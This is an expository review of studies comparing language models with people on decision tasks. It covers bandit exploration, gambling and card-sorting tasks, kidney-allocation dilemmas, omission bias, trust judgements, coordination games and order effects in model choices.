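Suppose that by round 10, option A has averaged a reward of 6 over seven tries and option B has averaged 4 over two tries, both with a standard deviation of 3. Then f(10) is about 54, and 2 ln f(10) is about 7.98. A's bonus is 3 × √(7.98/7), or 3.2, and B's is 3 × √(7.98/2), or 6.0. Adding each bonus to its average gives scores of 9.2 for A and 10.0 for B, so the rule picks B despite its lower average. If B gives a reward of 4 again, and its standard deviation stays at 3 for simplicity, its score in round 11 falls to 9.0. A's score is now 9.3, so the rule switches back to A.

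This is directed exploration, because the rule favors the option whose value is most uncertain. Random exploration is cruder. The ε-greedy rule, for example, picks the option that looks best in most rounds and picks at random in the rest. People combine both kinds.

### Four decks of cards

Li and colleagues tested five models and 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The people were 19 years old on average and took part at two universities in Xi'an, China, in 2024. Each prompt included a record of all previous rounds and required the model to give its reasons before choosing. The people saw a result page after each round, but the description of their version doesn't mention a record of earlier rounds, so better access to past results may explain part of any advantage the models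 had.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from one of four decks in each of 80 rounds. Decks A and B pay more per draw than C and D, but their penalties are large enough to make them worse in the long run. C and D are equally good. Penalties are rarer in B and D than in A and C.

All five models beat the people. Claude had the highest median score, and every model except GPT-4o came close to the results of UCB and ε-greedy. In the last ten rounds, people took 62% of their cards from the two good decks, GPT-4o took 71% and the other models took at least 95%. The table breaks down those choices and gives the average values of four fitted parameters.

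| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Past value kept (A) | Sensitivity to amounts (α) | Loss aversion (λ) | Consistency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
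| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |

Li and colleagues call A a learning rate, but in their formula it is the share of a deck's accumulated value that survives each round:

new value = A × old value + value of the latest payoff, if the player chose that deck

At the human average of 0.71, about 3% of a payoff's effect remains after ten rounds, compared with 80% at DeepSeek-R1's 0.98. The models behaved as if they had long memories, which is unsurprising given the record in the prompt. The formula implies that people weigh recent and past outcomes less evenly than the models do, although Li and colleagues describe people as weighing them more evenly.

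People were also less sensitive than the models to the size of a payoff. At people's α, a payoff ten times as large counts only about twice as much, compared with seven to nine times as much for the models. The differences in loss aversion are harder to interpret, since the human median was only 0.59 and there was wide variation around the average. The uneven split between C and D did not reduce the models' earnings. Li and colleagues attribute the split to how often penalties occur, but the two reasoning models preferred the deck with frequent small penalties, while the other three preferred the deck with rare ones.

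### Bets that rise with the odds

The Cambridge Gambling Task shows the odds, so the player doesn't need to learn them and only has to decide how much to stake. In each of 64 rounds, the player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. The player guesses that box's colour and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current points. The split between the colours ranges from 6:4 to 9:1, and the points reset to 100 every eight rounds.

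People raised their bets sharply as the odds improved, starting from about 25% of their points at 6:4. Most models bet about the same share of their points whatever the odds. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90%, Claude more than 60% and GPT-4o generally less than 50%. Gemini usually staked less than 30%, but bet noticeably more when the odds were best.

Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outscored the people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini did worse. All five models almost always guessed the more common colour, but people often failed to do so when the ratio of colours was 6:4.

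Whether flat betting is a mistake depends on the goal. At 6:4, a player who stakes 95 of 100 points has a 60% chance of ending up with 195 and a 40% chance of ending up with 5, for an expected score of 119. Staking 25 points gives an expected score of 105. Someone who cares only about the expected score should bet 95% every time, as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 nearly did, but a single loss wipes out almost everything. For steady growth over many rounds, the best stake at these even payouts is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. The human pattern is closer to this strategy, while GPT-4o's flat, moderate bets suit neither goal.

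Li and colleagues point out that failing to adjust bets to the odds is a common sign of addiction and depression in people. They treat the models' flat betting as a reason not to use models in place of human participants, and that conclusion holds even if flat betting earns more points.

Their fitted parameters for this task need careful interpretation. The models scored between 4.3 and 5.0 on "probability distortion", compared with 2.9 for people. Li and colleagues take this to mean that models treat likely events as even more likely than they are. But the same parameter also sets how often the formula predicts a guess of the more common colour, so a model that always guesses that colour will push the estimate towards the maximum of 5, however it judges the odds. The risk-aversion estimates reflect the bets more directly, with GPT-4o and Gemini more cautious than people and the other three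 much bolder.

GPT-4o kept betting at a steady level in 19 variations of the prompt, including different temperatures, rescaled points and assigned ages or ethnicities. Its tendency to choose the more common colour was less stable and did not persist when the prompt presented the game as an economic or medical decision. Li and colleagues ran these checks only on GPT-4o, ten times per variation.

### A rule that changes without warning

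In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches each new item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number. The player uses feedback of "correct" or "incorrect" to work out which attribute counts. The rule changes after eight correct matches in a row. Players know that it can change but are not told when.

DeepSeek-R1 matched the people over 64 rounds, and the other four models beat them. All five models had some extra help, because the prompt repeated the reasons they had given in earlier rounds. The four models that beat people mostly made perseverative errors, in which the player applies the old rule after it has changed, while people mostly made unrelated errors. This doesn't necessarily mean the models were rigid. Even a perfect player will usually make one perseverative error after each change, because that error reveals the change, so a player who makes few other mistakes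 will make mostly perseverative ones.

The fitted values suggest that the models adjusted slightly more to feedback than people did. Sensitivity to being told "incorrect" averaged 0.92 for people and between 0.95 and 1.00 for the models. Sensitivity to "correct" was 0.997 for people and above 0.999 for every model except DeepSeek-R1. This second difference is statistically clear but negligible in practice.

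The good results on card sorting have held up with newer models, at least in text. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on card sorting and two other psychological tests. More models reached the human range on card sorting than on the other two tests, and the best matched or exceeded it. Weaker models struggled when the cards were images. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted from it or returned to one that feedback had already ruled out.

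Haznitrama and colleagues also tested people with and without a written history. Their average score was 0.78 without the history and 0.84 with it, which supports the suspicion that memory accounts for part of the gap in the earlier study. The study by Haznitrama and colleagues had only 11 participants, so the human range is a rough guide.

### Reasoning and drifting payoffs

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people on two bandit tasks. One had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The other had four options and lasted 300 rounds. Each option's average payoff drifted at random but was pulled back towards 50. An option that starts at 80 is expected to lose half of its 30-point lead over 50 in about 42 rounds, so the option that is best early on rarely stays the best.

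Each conversational model answered either directly or after being asked to think out loud. Zhang and colleagues treat the last model listed for each company as its reasoning model, although Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash as an ordinary chat model. Lower regret is better.

| Player | Regret, two fixed options | Regret, four drifting options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 13.5 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking out loud | 12.7 | 2,473 |
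| o3-mini | 14.1 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 10.7 | 3,248 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, thinking out loud | 13.2 | 2,307 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.7 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 10.9 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 16.6 | 1,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0 | 1,532 |
| People | 11.3 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 14.7 | 2,308 |

Reasoning did little to reduce regret in the short game and often increased it. It led models to try the less familiar option more often, and ten rounds left them little time to benefit from what they learned. In the long game, reasoning roughly halved regret and brought two of the models to the same level as people. UCB did badly in that game because it is designed for fixed payoffs.

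The models and UCB also exploited most heavily around round 50, then adjusted as evidence of drift built up. People exploited at a steadier rate. Zhang and colleagues estimated an uncertainty bonus from each player's choices and got a positive value for people in the drifting task and a negative one for every model. They conclude that the models failed to explore in a directed way. But the same fit gives UCB a value of about −10, even though UCB has an uncertainty bonus built in. The fit calculates uncertainty the way a player who knows about the drift would, so a negative value may mean that the player treated the payoffs as fixed.

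*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates collecting evidence from using it. Players were given four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, they had to name the 90% button. A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People averaged about 61%, and so did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini.

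Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models used the evidence at least as well as people did. Every model still collected evidence less well than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the most likely button, so the models' problem was poorly targeted presses, not too little variety. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's presses were almost unrelated to what it had seen.

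### Settling too early

A player that stops exploring after a few lucky results may never find the best option. In one test, each model had 50 chances to hand a task to one of two other models. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports that in most of the 30 runs, a model committed to one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it to the end, often choosing the worse partner. The UCB algorithm usually settled on the better partner and still tried the other occasionally.

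Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found the same rigidity in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The models chose between planets X and Y 100 times, answering with a single letter each time. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, people divided their choices about evenly, but at temperature 0 each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs.

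Settling early did not reduce the models' earnings, because the planets were equally good. When X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models earned 73 to 74 coins at temperature 0, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But they nearly always started with X, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much models lose when they settle early on the worse planet.

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much models lose by exploring too little, using tasks where the best option is easy to miss. In one task, models could check the height of a hidden curve at a limited number of points. The curve had many modest peaks and one high, narrow one. A simple comparison program spread 80% of its checks across the whole range, then searched near the best point it had found. With 48 checks, the program reached 97% of the maximum height, while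 GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off reached 72%. In a second task, the best rewards in a branching tree were on branches that started badly. After 60 checks, GPT-5 reached 77% of the maximum and the program reached 97%.

These figures come from one example of each task, but JafariRaviz and colleagues found the same overall trend across 50 examples. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 95% on the tree. In *TextBandit* (2025), a version of the same model, Qwen3-4B, picked the best option 89% of the time, compared with 38% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

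So early settling still appears in models as recent as GPT-5, released in August 2025. The card-sorting and search tests don't include any models released in 2026.

### Why models settle and what helps

Wang and colleagues explain the stubbornness by slow learning combined with very consistent choice. Their learning rate, which they estimate at 0.09 to 0.33, is the share of the gap between expected and actual reward that the player adds to its expectation. A low rate means much the same as a high A in the Iowa task, because in both cases old results keep their influence. A small early lead then decides most later choices. However, nearly all their estimates of consistency are at the maximum they allowed. Their formula also has no term for repeating the last choice, so a habit of repetition could produce the same data.

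The names of the options matter too. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explore less when a label suggests a good payoff, which improves results if the label is accurate but badly damages them if it is misleading. An agent choosing between suppliers called "Premium" and "Budget" may therefore favour one before it has ordered from either.

A model can also settle on an action partway through its reasoning about a single decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test that interrupts a model's written reasoning at successive points and forces an answer. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model eventually stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had usually been stable for hundreds of tokens. Later reasoning that leaves the action unchanged isn't necessarily wasted,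 since the model may already have been right.

Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.5 in the planet game switched after 51% of its failures, and its earnings fell from 74 coins to 50. About 2% of its answers were invalid, far too few to explain the drop. Random switching made it leave the better planet without learning anything useful.

Asking a model to reason works better in some tasks than in others. In the drifting game, asking DeepSeek-V3 to think out loud produced about nine-tenths of the improvement seen in DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training the same base model further in reasoning. But in all seven comparisons on the tasks with traps, GPT-5 mini scored lower with reasoning turned on. Another approach is to train a model specifically to explore, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

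Changing how the model searches looks more promising there. JafariRaviz and colleagues divided a fixed number of checks among several independent runs and kept the best result. They prove that this cannot help a perfect player on their tasks, but it consistently helped the models, presumably because each new run could avoid getting stuck where the last one had. Replacing the full history with a periodic summary also improved the models' results.

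## Moral choices, judgements of people and strategic games

The gambles and bandit tasks affected only the player, so researchers could score them by payoff. Many decisions that people bring to models affect someone else, such as a patient or a loan applicant, or turn out well only if other people make compatible choices. The moral questions have no formula for the right answer, so researchers usually compare models' answers with those of samples of people.

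### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. According to the prompt, the other patient will probably die within a year. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human answers come from earlier studies. Fetzer (2026) notes in *Who gets the kidney?* that the participants in those studies had no specified medical training.

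The first test used 14 pairs of patients from *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which gives each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. The patients differed in one trait in nine pairs and in several traits in the other five. Each model went through the series 60 times at temperature 1, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models disagreed with one another about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave the kidney to the patient with fewer, against the human majority.

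The choices about dependents were also the least stable. Listing the patients in the opposite order changed Claude's preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs, though it never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For two pairs in the temperature checks, GPT-4o always chose one patient at temperature 1 and always chose the other at 0 and 2, and several other models did much the same. Changing only the randomness shouldn't reverse a firm choice and then reverse it back, so it seems more likely that the runs differed in how they listed or recorded the patients.

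The second test shows how the models combined traits. It used eight patient profiles, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). The models chose between every pair of profiles, and a profile's win rate is the percentage of its pairings in which it got the kidney. The table compares two models' win rates with those that a strict rule would produce. Under a strict age rule, for instance, any 30-year-old beats any 70-year-old, drinking matters only when the patients are the same age, and health matters only when their age and drinking are both the same.

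| Patient | Strict rule, age first | DeepSeek-R1 | Strict rule, drinking first | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Young, light drinker, past cancer | 86 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 71 | 72 | 43 | 43 |
| Young, heavy drinker, past cancer | 57 | 53 | 29 | 34 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 43 | 47 | 71 | 68 |
| Old, light drinker, past cancer | 29 | 31 | 57 | 51 |
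| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 14 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Old, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each of the two models nearly follows a strict rule, but the rules differ. The 289 human participants also tended to put age first, yet they ranked a healthy older light drinker above a young heavy drinker with past cancer, so two poor traits could together outweigh youth. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the eight profiles in the same order as the participants.

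GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation, but put age strictly first when each comparison started a new one, so these rankings should not be treated as fixed values.

In a third test, Dickerson and colleagues separated easy cases from disputed ones. When one patient was better on every trait, over 90% of people typically agreed, and the models chose the same patient. When traits conflicted, most models often went against the human majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. They also often did not let a patient's dependents make up for serious crimes, even where people did.

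### Flipping a coin

Across the 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient in about 17% of their answers, while the eight models with reported figures did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. This is weak evidence that a model is more decisive than a person, because the human figure combines answers from people who may each hold firm but different views.

The coin-flip option gives better evidence because every respondent can use it. When the researchers offered it as a third choice, people chose it in all kinds of scenarios, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing "Flip a coin" with phrases such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" did not make the models choose the third option much more often.

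Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. If he is right, people sometimes choose a coin flip even when they don't think the two patients have equal claims. The even spread of human coin flips across scenarios also suggests this, since people who flipped only in close cases would do so more in some scenarios than in others. People hesitate more than models, but the data do not show that they hesitate more when the choice is close.

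Training can lead a model to flip a coin instead of choosing, but often not on the same decisions as people. Dickerson and colleagues retrained four small and medium-sized open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on ten further decisions by each person. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when there were two options, and from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was a third. After retraining, the models did flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

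Showing a model examples in the prompt worked even less well. After reading 20 decisions by one person, GPT-4o predicted that person's other choices with 57% accuracy, down from 61% without the examples. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions, reached 77% from the same 20 decisions, so the examples contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to use. An assistant that has seen a user's past moral choices may still not choose as the user would.

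### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Many moral questions are about whether to step in at all. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The choice can be worded as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving.

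Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. They looked for omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and yes–no bias, which is a preference for answering "no" regardless of what that answer means doing. Researchers can tell the two apart by rewording a question so that "no" sometimes means acting.

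*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 responded to dilemmas compared with people. In 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. The models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. In the other nine dilemmas, which set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people. The biases towards inaction and "no" appeared again in a second study, which used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, which used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

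A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version tuned for chat showed both biases, but the version with only the initial text training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that the biases came from tuning the model towards what a company and its users consider good chatbot behaviour. The comparison supports this conclusion for Llama 3.1, but it doesn't identify which part of the tuning was responsible. The same comparison can't be made for the commercial models because their untuned versions aren't available.

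Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test in *OMIT the Action*. They wrote 218 pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model decides whether to give it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless someone objects, and the model decides whether to object. A consistent model would answer "yes" and then "no" to have the deer killed, or "no" and then "yes" to have it left alive. The researchers count two "no" answers as omission bias.

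Gemma 3 12B answered "no" twice in 55% of pairs and "yes" twice in 1%. Random answers would give 25% of each, so noise does not explain the result. Larger models were less biased toward "no". The rate of two "no" answers fell to 30% in Gemma 3 27B, and from 49% to 11% between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward "yes", with two "no" answers in 6% of pairs and two "yes" answers in 23%.

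These rates probably overstate how often models prefer inaction. "No" means doing nothing in both versions, so a model that simply tends to answer "no" would score as if it had omission bias. This test can't separate those explanations, as Cheung and colleagues' rewordings could. Lee and colleagues also kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when answering from the standpoint of five schools of moral philosophy. The average rate across the eight models was about 30% on these scenarios, but 17% on a random sample from the full set. Prompts that asked a model to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though sometimes the model then favoured action too much.

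Question wording also casts doubt on earlier comparisons between models and people. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 broadly shared human preferences about whom a self-driving car should save, but may have been more uncompromising. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) then found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers to such questions. Oh and Demberg argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

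### Deciding whom to trust

When a bank uses a model to decide how much to lend someone, the model also has to judge how far to trust that person. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied such decisions in 43,200 simulations with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models with human participants. The five scenarios were rating a manager, lending to a business owner, donating to someone starting a nonprofit, joining a guided trip and leaving children with a babysitter.

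The researchers varied three qualities that psychologists use to explain trust: competence (skill in the relevant area), benevolence (concern for the other person's interests) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). They also varied gender, age and religion. Because they changed these details systematically, they could estimate how much each one affected the decision.

People and models both responded to the qualities in the expected direction, but models responded more strongly. Describing a manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. For benevolence the increases were 3.29 and 1.49, and for integrity 3.22 and 1.28. People who thought someone competent also tended to think them kind and honest, while the models' three judgements were more separate.

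A simple formula based on the three qualities predicted the models' decisions much better than it predicted people's. Lerman and Dover interpret this as a sign that the models are rigid, but part of the gap probably comes from pooling people who use a rating scale differently or think differently about money.

Some models gave larger loans to older applicants and to men, and some changed their donations according to the recipient's religion. People showed weaker and less consistent effects. With this many simulations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The size of the difference matters more to an applicant, and it ranged from a substantial advantage in some models to almost nothing in others. A lender would therefore need to test its own model on matched applications that differ only in details such as age or gender. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with ethical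 dilemmas and also found biases involving protected characteristics in all nine models they tested. The favoured groups depended on the model and the dilemma.

### Games with a payoff table

In a strategic game, the outcome depends on what someone else chooses at the same time. A payoff table lists the result of each combination of choices. This one shows a prisoner's dilemma, with the first player's points listed first.

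| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. When the game is repeated, each player can respond to what the other did before. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 points each. Suppose the second player defects once, in round 3. If the first player answers with one defection and both then cooperate again, each ends with 29. If the defection leads both to defect from round 4 onwards, the first player ends with 13 and the second with 18.

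*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 did well in games of this type, which reward self-interest. It kept defecting after a partner had defected once. It did worse in the battle of the sexes, a game about two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If meeting at one event gives them 10 and 7 points, meeting at the other gives them 7 and 10, and missing each other gives them nothing, they can average 8.5 points each per round by alternating between the events. GPT-4 struggled to alternate, but coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

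Other models did better in the same kind of game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), by the end of the repeated rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Human partners would add another difficulty, since *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced an AI.

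### Fifteen commuters

A two-player table leaves out crowds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, had groups of 15 players commute for 40 simulated days, with four route choices a day. Nine players chose between one local road and an expressway, and six chose between another local road and the same expressway. The travel time on each road was

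time = a × (1 + α(n / s)⁴)

where n is the number of players on the road, a is the time when it is empty, s is its capacity and α sets how much traffic slows it. For the expressway, a = 5, α = 0.075 and s = 3. Five players can cross it in 7.9 units of time and seven in 16.1, but an eighth raises the time to 24.0. If all 15 take it, the journey lasts 239.

With seven players on the expressway and four on each local road, everyone travels for about 16 units and nobody gains by switching. The average would fall to 14.1 if five players used each road, but that arrangement is unstable because the local roads would take 17.3 and a player who moved to the expressway would take only 11.

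Five groups of each kind played the game. The reinforcement-learning program learned by trial and error which choices brought rewards. The table shows the group's total travel time per choice (which would be about 240 if nobody could gain by switching), the number of switches per player per day, and the share of players who at first stuck to their route regardless of traffic.

| Players | Total travel time | Switches a day | Stuck to their route |
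|---|---|---|---|
| People | 270 | 0.78 | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 246 | 0.71 | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 370 | 0.17 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 339 | 1.24 | 23% |

The two language models failed in opposite ways. Most GPT-3.5 players crowded onto the expressway at the start and were slow to leave it. GPT-4o players often moved to whichever road had just been fastest, which fails when many others do the same. People switched roads less as they learned, and by the end 64% of them kept to one route.

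Wang and colleagues blame a weak grasp of what others will do, too little variety among the players and a lack of experience of the physical world. The results fit the first two explanations, but the experiment did not test the third. Fifteen copies of one model with similar information are likely to reason alike, so a road that attracts one copy will attract many. The comparison with the reinforcement learning program is also uneven, because the researchers designed its inputs and rewards for this game but gave the language models only neutral instructions.

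*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) proposes a remedy for the herding. One model represents a group of travellers and names the routes that should get more traffic. A fixed rule then moves part of the group to those routes, in steps that shrink over time, so the group never switches all at once.

Newer models can match people on average without behaving like them individually. In *Similar aggregate but divergent disaggregate responses in human and AI*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max a repeated choice between standard and slow delivery. All three groups moved towards slow delivery when rewards and penalties encouraged it, but the patterns behind those averages differed.

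### Whether differing from people is a fault

Performance in the commuting game can be measured by travel time, without comparison to people. GPT-4o did badly on this measure, and that would be true even if people had done worse. The kidney cases have no such measure, so a difference between a model and the human majority does not by itself show which is wrong. In group dilemmas, models were more altruistic than the people in these studies, but few would call the models' generosity a defect just because people were less generous. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that avoiding human errors does not make a model a good decision-maker either.

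Some faults can be identified without comparing the model to people. A model that recommends leaving the call under one wording and staying under another is inconsistent, because the situation and the available actions are the same. Omission bias is less clearly a fault. Someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it could refuse both to order the deer's death and to stop the friend. Those two refusals are inconsistent only if the outcome is all that matters, which many moral philosophers deny.

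The best argument for matching models to people's judgements in trade-offs between patients is legitimacy. A public body that allocates scarce organs answers to the public, so a model that gives no weight to patients' dependents could be wrong for that job even if a philosopher could defend ignoring them. But this argument requires judgements from the public that the body serves. The participants in the kidney studies came mainly from Western, educated populations, and they judged simplified cases without the medical and legal constraints of real allocation. Retraining a model on their answers would reproduce their preferences, including any that a hospital would reject.

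Rigid choices also matter because of scale. A doctor with unusual priorities affects that doctor's patients, while a model used in many hospitals could apply the same priorities in all of them. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing several defensible recommendations, each with a calibrated frequency. Those frequencies would have to come from surveys of people, because running the model 100 times would mostly return the same answer, and raising the temperature would add randomness that doesn't represent anyone's view.

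## Why the same question can get different answers

Suppose an employer asks a model which of two nurses to hire, then asks again the next day and gets the other name. The prompt may have been the same, but the software randomly chose a different token. The prompt may have changed in a way that shouldn't matter, such as which nurse was listed first. Or the second prompt may have included relevant new information, such as that one nurse's licence had lapsed.

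Repeating the question averages out the random draws, but not a preference for the first name on the list, which pushes every run the same way. The answer often should change when relevant facts do, so consistency can be a mistake, as it would be if a model kept recommending the nurse without a licence.

### The order-swap test

To measure an order effect, a researcher asks the same question many times with the options in each order and compares the two sets of answers. Suppose a model picks option A in 90% of runs when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. Its average across the two orders is 65%, a mild preference for A, and its order effect is 90 − 40 = 50 points. A researcher who tested only one order would report either a strong preference for A or a preference for B, depending on which option came first.

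If the model answers with a single letter at temperature 1, the sampling formula converts these figures into score gaps. A scores 2.2 higher than B when A comes first and 0.4 lower when A comes second. Both gaps fit an advantage of 0.9 for A itself and 1.3 for whichever option comes first. The table shows what the same scores would produce at other temperatures.

| Temperature | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Average | Order effect |
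|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| 0.5 | 99% | 31% | 65% | 68 points |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50 points |
| 2 | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |

Temperature 0 makes this order effect as large as it can be. Being listed first raises an option's chances more than A's own advantage does, so the model always picks the first option. A's average across the two orders is then 50%, which doesn't show the model's preference for A.

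The test needs a fair number of runs. The margin of error for the estimated order effect is about 36 points with ten runs in each order and about 16 points with 50.

A quicker check counts how often a model picks the first option across many different questions. In *PerSo* (2026), a test about persuasion, 12 of 15 models picked the first option 45% to 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models leaned towards the second. A figure near 50% can mislead, though, because a model that favours the first option on half the questions and the second on the rest will score 50% even if order decides every answer.

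### Good options and weak options

*Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) found order effects that run in opposite directions. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés for four professions, including nursing and journalism. Those three and six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also chose wall colours for a child's room. Colours have no gender or work history, so fewer other biases can interfere. The researchers sorted the options into four tiers of quality and compared options within a tier.

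The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were weak. Each model switched at a different level of quality. The table shows the tiers in which each of the three main models favoured the first option.

| Model | Colours | Résumés |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Top two tiers | Top tier |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top tier | Top tier |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three tiers | Top two tiers |

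With three options, the models again favoured the first when all were good and a later one, sometimes the middle one, when all were weak. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini always picked the middle colour in the second-lowest tier. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may judge each option against an implicit standard, which would raise its rating of good options and lower its rating of weak ones as it reads them. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain a preference for the middle.

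They also found that order can lead a model to choose the option it likes less. If swapping the options changes the answer at temperature 0, the model may be indifferent, with position only breaking the tie. Or it may have what they call a fragile preference, a real one that position overrides, like the preference for A in the worked example. Repeated runs at temperature 1 can distinguish the two, because only a real preference moves the average away from 50%. Of 12 colour pairs, one per tier for each of the three main models, eight showed a statistically significant preference. In one résumé comparison, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

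No employer judged the résumés, so "worse" here means only that the model chose that applicant less often on average. A ratio of 1.5 is only a 60:40 preference. The researchers deliberately selected options whose order had already changed an answer at temperature 0, so we can't tell from the study how often order decides ordinary choices, or whether it could make the model reject a clearly stronger applicant.

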